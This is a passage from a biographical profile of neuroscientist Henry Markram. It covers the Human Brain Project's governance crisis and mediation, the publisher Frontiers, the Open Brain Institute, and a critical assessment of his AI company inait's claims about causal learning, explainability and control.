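Accounts disagree about who set up the mediation. Theil's article says Markram initiated it. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a 2023 article first published by Nature, says the EU formed the committee. Research Professional News reported that the Commission had requested the committee's report.

The project's board of directors set up the mediation. In slides for its funders, the Human Brain Project (2015) states that the board decided in October 2014 to launch it, with Wolfgang Marquardt of the Jülich research centre in Germany as chair. Philippe Gillet of EPFL had become the board's president the month before. In Science|Business' *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project* (2015), Mainen, who had no reason to flatter the project, also said that the HBP had organised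 the process. The Commission ran a separate review, which appeared only days before the mediators' report, and this may explain the confusion over who set up the mediation.

All but two of the mediation committee's 27 members endorsed almost every point the critics had made. Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist at University College London, had signed the open letter before joining the committee.

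Its 53-page report found serious conflicts of interest. Markram and two other scientists controlled the board of directors, which decided how to distribute money among 112 institutions. The board's decisions benefited projects run by Markram and other board members. As a member of every advisory board, Markram was also helping to advise himself.

On the science, the report called the project "visionary" but "overly ambitious in relation to the simulation of the whole human brain", according to the World Economic Forum's *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project* (2015), which adds that the mediators also found the promised health benefits overly ambitious. They warned that unrealistic expectations had damaged the project's scientific credibility. They wanted cognitive neuroscience back in the core programme and, according to the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, experiments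 with primates. Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015) reports that they also wanted the simulation divided into smaller, better-defined computing problems. But they supported the software and data platforms, as did critics such as Dayan and Mainen.

The board voted on 26 February 2015 to disband the executive committee, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe’s Human Brain Project* (2015). The Commission's review followed in early March and also called for changes in governance. By the time the mediators' report came out on 19 March, the board had voted to restore cognitive neuroscience. A 22-member governing board eventually replaced the three executives.

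Markram's leadership ended because the vote abolished the body through which he had led the project, which also removed Frackowiak and Meier. Reports of the vote mention no personal request that Markram resign, and the project's slides list only "Concentration of power reduced", so it is more accurate to say that he lost his post than that he resigned or was individually dismissed. His research group remained in the HBP, but like every other group it now had to reapply for money every two years. By autumn 2015 he was sending a representative to internal meetings instead of attending, according to Christoph Ebell, the project's new executive director. Theil writes that Markram's own management had also ordered him not to talk to the press.

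In the 2023 Scientific American article, Markram attributes the conflict to a dispute about funding for the different parts of the project, and says that some neuroscientists "were not ready to be united under a single vision". His account is partly right, since the cuts did take money from particular laboratories. But most of the governance findings were unrelated to anyone's view of simulation. A scientist who fully accepted Markram's plan could still object that he helped allocate funds to his own work.

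### The Commission's share of the blame

Theil mainly blamed Brussels. The flagship programme was industrial policy as much as science, and it rewarded applicants who promised a great deal. Ebell told him that scientists and officials kept making the claims more exciting until everyone was repeating them. A jury of 25 experts, only one of them certainly a neuroscientist, chose the winners, and the Commission never published their names. It then failed to insist on ordinary checks on the project's management. Andreas Herz, a member of the mediation committee, went further, saying that the real problem was how the EU made decisions, not the HBP.

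Frégnac and Laurent had made a similar point a year earlier. They noted that even small public grants come with strict oversight, yet the Commission had given nearly all the power over a huge project to one university and three investigators. The graphene flagship, which received its award in the same competition, caused little controversy. It put all its subproject leaders on an executive board and had the simpler task of finding commercial uses for a known material.

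The comparison with graphene supports the charge that the Commission was negligent, because a safer structure was possible under the same rules. It does less to excuse Markram, who had made his ten-year promise in public a year before the Commission called for proposals and who sat on the committee that cut cognitive neuroscience. The Commission made his forecast more valuable and left him with too much power, but he was responsible for the forecast and for how he used that power. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist outside the project, doubts that the HBP would have won its funding without some "ridiculously ambitious goal".

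### What the project received and produced

The HBP ran until September 2023. EPFL coordinated it for most of that time, then handed over to EBRAINS, a Belgian non-profit that grew out of the project. The HBP received €607 million of the promised €1 billion, including €406 million from the EU. The 2015 plan had foreseen about €500 million each from the Commission and the other funders, so the Commission paid about four-fifths of its share and the others paid about two-fifths of theirs. The mediators had warned in 2015 that national agencies were reluctant to take part.

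*Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), an official assessment, instead describes the whole €607 million as EU funding. The lower figure of €406 million for the EU is almost certainly right. The core grants that the project planned in 2015 for the period up to September 2023 add up to €381 million, and the EU contributed another €25 million in 2018 for supercomputing and data storage. A further planned grant of €100 million would have extended the project to 2025.

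Pipa and colleagues, a panel of five experts writing for the Commission, judged the project very positively. They counted more than 3,000 publications by over 500 researchers at 155 institutions, and 12 new companies. They praised a detailed three-dimensional atlas of the human brain, computers built to work somewhat like neurons, and personalised brain models for planning epilepsy surgery. A clinical trial of those models had recruited 356 people at 11 French hospitals by 2023. The most lasting product may be the EBRAINS platform, which offers researchers data, models and computing power.

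However, the panel considered building such a digital infrastructure to be the project's specific objective. That objective is much closer to what the mediators endorsed in 2015 than to what Markram promised in 2009. The HBP never simulated a whole human brain, and its members disagreed about how much its many results amounted to as a whole. Frégnac, still a participant at the end, said, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain."

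## What did he co-found outside the university, and what does he say about AI?

While running Blue Brain, Markram co-founded two companies, the scientific publisher Frontiers and the AI developer inait. After Blue Brain closed, he and his wife Kamila launched the Open Brain Institute to keep the project's models and software in use.

### Frontiers

The Markrams founded Frontiers, an open-access publisher, in Lausanne in 2007. Its first journal was Frontiers in Neuroscience. Anyone can read Frontiers articles for free. Authors or their institutions pay a fee for each published article, whereas older journals mostly rely on library subscriptions.

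Frontiers also handles peer review differently from most older journals, where anonymous reviewers send reports to an editor, who considers a paper's importance as well as whether it is right. Frontiers publishes the reviewers' names with accepted articles and has reviewers discuss the manuscript with its authors in an online forum. It asks reviewers to judge whether the work is sound and leaves readers to judge its importance.

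Frontiers grew from 54 journals in early 2016 to more than 220 in 2026, and in 2022 it employed over 1,400 people in 14 countries. EPFL's 2021 brochure *Brain Mind Institute* lists it first among the "highly successful new companies" that the institute's researchers helped to found. Markram is the chairman of Frontiers. The main 2010 paper on the "intense world" theory of autism, which he wrote with Kamila Markram, appeared in its journal Frontiers in Human Neuroscience.

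Most criticism of Frontiers concerns its incentive to accept many articles, since it earns a fee for each one it accepts. Adam Marcus and Ivan Oransky, who run the watchdog site Retraction Watch, wrote in 2017 that Frontiers' acceptance rate was reportedly near 90%. Some researchers complained in 2015 that the company's software gave reviewers no way to recommend rejection. Frontiers maintains that reviewers can recommend rejection for specified reasons.

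The worst dispute came in May 2015, when Frontiers removed 31 editors of two medical journals after they complained that company staff were interfering in editorial decisions. Nature Publishing Group, which had invested in Frontiers two years earlier, then ended their collaboration. That October Jeffrey Beall, a librarian at the University of Colorado, added Frontiers to his widely used list of possible "predatory" publishers, meaning ones that take authors' money without reviewing their work properly. Some scientists thought it unfair that one man could cast doubt on so many papers. The Committee on Publication Ethics, of which Frontiers was a member, acknowledged that some editors were uncomfortable with Frontiers' procedures but saw no attempt to deceive anyone about them. In 2016 Frontiers demanded that Beall's university make him retract his claims, and in January 2017 he took the list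 down.

"Predatory" is too strong a word for Frontiers as a whole. The Norwegian Scientific Index, a national register which grades journals, lists 159 Frontiers titles in 2026. It rates more than 145 as standard academic journals, two as top-level and five as not academic. The evidence about Frontiers' quality control is more damaging. In 2023 Inria, the French computer science institute, urged "extreme vigilance" about the quality of Frontiers articles. Researchers showed in 2024 that Frontiers and two other publishers had greatly expanded their special issues and were accepting papers for them very quickly. Another group estimated in 2026 that more than 20% of Frontiers' cancer papers probably came from paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated research.

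Frontiers has responded partly with technology. Since 2020 its editors have had an AI tool that checks for plagiarism and conflicts of interest and assesses the quality of manuscripts and reviews. In 2022 the company joined other publishers in a shared effort to detect paper-mill submissions. Despite these measures, one of its journals published a paper in 2024 with AI-generated figures, including a wildly inaccurate diagram of a rat's penis, and then retracted it.

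### The Open Brain Institute and his present posts

Walder Wyss (2025), the law firm that helped set up the foundation behind the Open Brain Institute, dates the institute's launch to March 2025. According to Markram's profile on the World Economic Forum website, it launched in January, with 43 former members of the Blue Brain team taking part. The staff may have started work in January, just after Blue Brain closed, and opened the service to the public in March.

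The institute offers virtual laboratories, online workspaces where researchers can use Blue Brain's data and tools. A user can take an existing model of a piece of mouse or rat brain, change it and run experiments on it, or build new ion channels, neurons and circuits. Markram told The Innovator that EPFL had given permission to release all this for free. He hopes the release will start a worldwide effort to build digital brains of many species.

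Markram compares a digital brain to the Hubble Space Telescope, because a researcher can watch every neuron and synapse in it at once. An experiment on a living animal captures only a small part of what is going on. Unlike a telescope, though, a simulation can show only what follows from the data and rules its builders put in. In the same interview, Markram estimated that researchers need to map only about 1% of a brain and can predict the rest. In 2010 he had told Discover that 5% or 10% of the data would constrain almost everything else. If the 1% estimate is right, users of the virtual laboratories are looking mostly at predictions, and they will still need animal experiments to find out which are true.

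He did not say who pays for the institute, which matters because large simulations use a lot of computing time. A government paid for Blue Brain's. Markram said that users could even build a human brain "if they have the money". It is also unclear how much research the institute has supported in 2026.

Markram no longer runs anything large at EPFL. Blue Brain has closed, and Carl Petersen was directing the Brain Mind Institute by 2021. The Innovator still introduced Markram as an EPFL professor of neuroscience in January 2026, and his World Economic Forum profile does the same. He is also president of the Open Brain Institute and chairman of inait. According to the Forum profile, his main work is now at inait, where he is teaching digital brains to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people can do.

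### inait

The name is a pun on "innate" and stands for Inherent Neural Artificial Intelligence Technologies. Markram argues that most human intelligence is innate, so engineers who copy the brain's structure closely enough get much of that intelligence without designing it. The company has operated since 2018, for most of that time in secret. Markram says it raised an initial $65 million from investors he did not name.

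Daniel Lütgehetmann, a researcher at inait, described its technology at a software conference in October 2025. According to the abstract of his talk, GOTO Copenhagen's *From Neural Networks to Digital Brains*, inait teaches "biologically accurate, digital copies of real brains" with its own learning rule. The abstract compares the rule to backpropagation, the standard way of training artificial neural networks. Backpropagation measures the error in a network's output, works backwards to find how much each connection contributed to it, and adjusts them all. In inait's system, each synapse instead changes based on what happens at that synapse, according to a summary of the talk on daily.dev, a site for programmers, also titled *From Neural Networks to Digital Brains*.

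Spike-timing-dependent plasticity, the effect that made Markram well known, is also a local rule of this kind. Because inait treats its own rule as proprietary, outsiders cannot tell how closely the two are related.

The most concrete result daily.dev reports is that a digital brain mastered the video game Pong in 11 games, while deep learning needed hundreds. More generally, it reports that digital brains learn 30 to 50 times faster in changing, interactive settings. That would be a real achievement, but its size depends on the details. A program that receives the ball's position has a much easier task than one that has to find the ball in a picture, and some deep-learning systems learn far faster than others. Pong is also a very simple game. The figures come from the company, and no published paper or independent test appears to support them. The same is true of a claim in the company directory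 ensun that inait's in-house trading system, Honma, earns "highly competitive returns".

#### The claim about cause and effect

Markram told The Innovator that inait had "solved how the brain learns cause and effect", and that other companies had only solved how to learn correlations. For example, a program could learn from years of records that umbrella sales and wet streets go together, and predict one from the other. But it could not determine from those records alone whether banning umbrellas would keep the streets dry. Someone able to impose the ban could find out by checking the streets. This is why Markram calls present AI an "observer" and the brain a "participant in the world".

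The distinction is sound, but other AI developers also build systems that act and learn from the results, a method called reinforcement learning. Researchers were using it to train deep networks to play Pong more than ten years ago. If inait has an advantage, it must be in how quickly or how well its systems learn by acting.

The idea also poorly fits inait's first product, which Markram says will let companies "extend an Excel sheet into the future". A spreadsheet of last year's sales records what happened, and no program can go back and try a different price. To recover causes from such a record, a program needs extra assumptions about how the business works, even if it has learned to play Pong well. Markram spoke of AI that can "participate causally in data" but did not explain how it would do so.

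#### Microsoft and the product dates

In March 2025 inait announced a collaboration with Microsoft. The companies agreed to develop and sell products together, using Microsoft's Azure cloud. They would begin with finance (trading algorithms, risk management and personal financial advice) and factory robots. Catrin Hinkel, the head of Microsoft Switzerland, called the technology "truly innovative". The agreement gives inait access to many customers, but it is weak evidence that the technology works, because the companies announced no test results and no investment by Microsoft.

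The Decoder's *Human Brain Project founder develops 'digital brains' with Microsoft* reports that the companies also expect the technology to use less energy than conventional AI. This is possible only if the digital brains are small, since simulating neurons in detail takes a lot of computation. The largest that daily.dev mentions has a million neurons, about one-seventieth of a mouse brain. So inait needs to show that quite small circuits can perform the tasks it intends them for.

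In January 2026 Markram gave The Innovator dates for three product ranges.

| Product range | Intended use | Date he gave |
|---|---|---|
| Future Complete | Forecasting, starting with financial services | Release during 2026 |
| Cognition Complete | Making decisions from an understanding of cause and effect | First version by June 2026 |
| Behavior Complete | Robots that adapt to people and changing surroundings | Early 2027 |

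He said that Future Complete was "ready to go" and that energy providers, banks and manufacturers would start testing it that month. It is unclear whether inait has since released it or met the June date for Cognition Complete.

### What he has said about machine minds

The earliest of these statements is probably Markram's undated interview with ISRAEL21c, which he gave after December 2006. ISRAEL21c describes him as director of the Brain Mind Institute, which Pierre Magistretti took over in 2008. The interview therefore most likely dates from 2007 or 2008, though journalists sometimes use outdated titles.

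In the interview he made two predictions that are hard to reconcile. He expected the brain model to have "most, if not all, human cognitive capabilities", but he also said that robots built from the research would be much better than existing ones and "still be far from human-like". He explained that the brain runs on about 30 watts, while a computer doing the same calculations would need thousands of gigawatts, roughly the average output of all the world's power stations at the time. A robot could not carry such a computer, but no laboratory could have run one either, and he still expected supercomputers to be powerful enough for the project by 2018.

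In an interview that Discover published in February 2010, Markram called consciousness an "emergent phenomenon", meaning a property of a whole system that none of its parts has. He compared it to a liquid turning into a gas, or to a machine that runs faster and faster until it suddenly flies. He did not know how much biological detail consciousness needs, but thought that Blue Brain might find out.

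When Markram's team added more biological detail to its Blue Brain model of a column of rat cortex, the model began to produce gamma oscillations, rhythms of about 40 to 80 cycles per second that nobody had programmed in. One well-known theory holds that these rhythms bind separate perceptions into a single conscious experience, but Markram said he did not think Blue Brain was conscious "at this point". Gamma rhythms also appear in slices of brain tissue in a dish, so they are poor evidence of consciousness by themselves.

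His plan to find out has a deeper problem, because building even a complete model that behaved exactly like a person would not settle whether it was conscious. Philosophers who think a mind consists in how its parts work together would say it was. Others, such as John Searle, argue that simulating a brain need not produce a mind, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

He also told Discover that neuroscientists were looking for thought in the wrong place. He believed that perception lies in the activity of a neuron's branches before it fires, and that spikes only reflect it. He thought researchers were "very close to the neural code" and would be able to read thoughts once they had it. When inait began work eight years later, deciphering that code was still one of its tasks.

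By January 2026 he expected much more of machines. He told The Innovator that current AI "captures knowledge, but it doesn't understand it". In his view, understanding comes only from being born into the world, growing up in it and learning what causes what. He promised robots that would be "lifelike" and interact with people in a human-like way. He also said that inait's AI would be explainable and easy to control.

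### How well do the 2026 claims hold up?

On explainability, he argues that a system trained on correlations is a black box, while in a causal system "you can trace the chain of causality" behind each decision. This conflates two meanings of "causal". The word can refer to which neurons in the circuit made others fire, or to how the system represents causes in the world, such as the effect of a port strike on deliveries.

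Anyone with a full simulation can trace which parts of it caused an output. Markram had made a similar point in 2010, when he said that his team could dissect the circuit to find which neurons were crucial to a rhythm. Engineers can already do this with an ordinary neural network by reading every number in it, changing any of them and seeing what happens to the output. The network is still a black box, because a list of millions of small causes does not explain why it turned down a loan. A manager wants an explanation such as that the applicant's income had fallen and the loan would otherwise have been approved. A digital brain with a million neurons has the same problem, and its biological detail adds more to trace. It would be a real advance if inait could extract the system's beliefs about the world in a form that people can check, but Markram did not describe how it would do this.

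He said inait would control each AI by giving it a "domain of responsibility", such as a supply chain, which it could not leave. This can still be compatible with the aim of general intelligence, because it limits only what the AI may do. A company can likewise employ a person of wide abilities and give them access only to the accounts. But the safety then comes from permissions and software barriers around the digital brain rather than from its brain-like design, and any other AI company can build the same barriers.

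His other promises make the limit harder to maintain. The AI is supposed to go on learning "every day, every second", so it will soon differ somewhat from the system a company tested before installing it. Managing a supply chain already involves suppliers, contracts, money and staff, so that domain is not very narrow. Markram also makes an exception for robots that explore space or mine asteroids, which would need much broader domains because nobody can foresee what they will meet.

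He also said in January that present AI lacks "the ability to act forward on new information". As a general statement, this was already wrong. In 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write programs, a computer tests them, and the models use the scores to write better ones. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. Nobody had found this method before, so the models could not have copied it from past data. The independent evaluator METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete about half the time, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. For the best models, that length has reached hours. To finish tasks that long, a model has to read the results of its own actions and change its approach when something fails.

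A narrower version of the claim is easier to defend. Those achievements were in mathematics and software, which are very different from the work of a robot on the Moon. Most models also stop changing their internal connections once training ends, so they retain little from one job to the next unless someone stores the information for them or retrains them. Learning continuously from experience would be valuable, and inait may be right to pursue it. But the company has not publicly shown that its digital brains can do any of the work that general models now do.

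Markram's definition of understanding makes it almost impossible to test whether a language model understands anything. If only a creature that has grown up in the world can understand, then no proof or finished work that a model produces counts as evidence that it does.

Markram has published little on AI risk or regulation. His World Economic Forum profile divides his roughly 450 papers into about 150 on synaptic learning and the fine structure of the brain and about 300 on building digital copies of it. He has discussed safety mainly in short answers to interviewers, and the reassurances he gives have changed. When ISRAEL21c raised futurists' fears of artificial brains, he answered that the machines would not be much like people. In 2026 he was promising machines that would be much like people, and he said their owners could keep them within limits.
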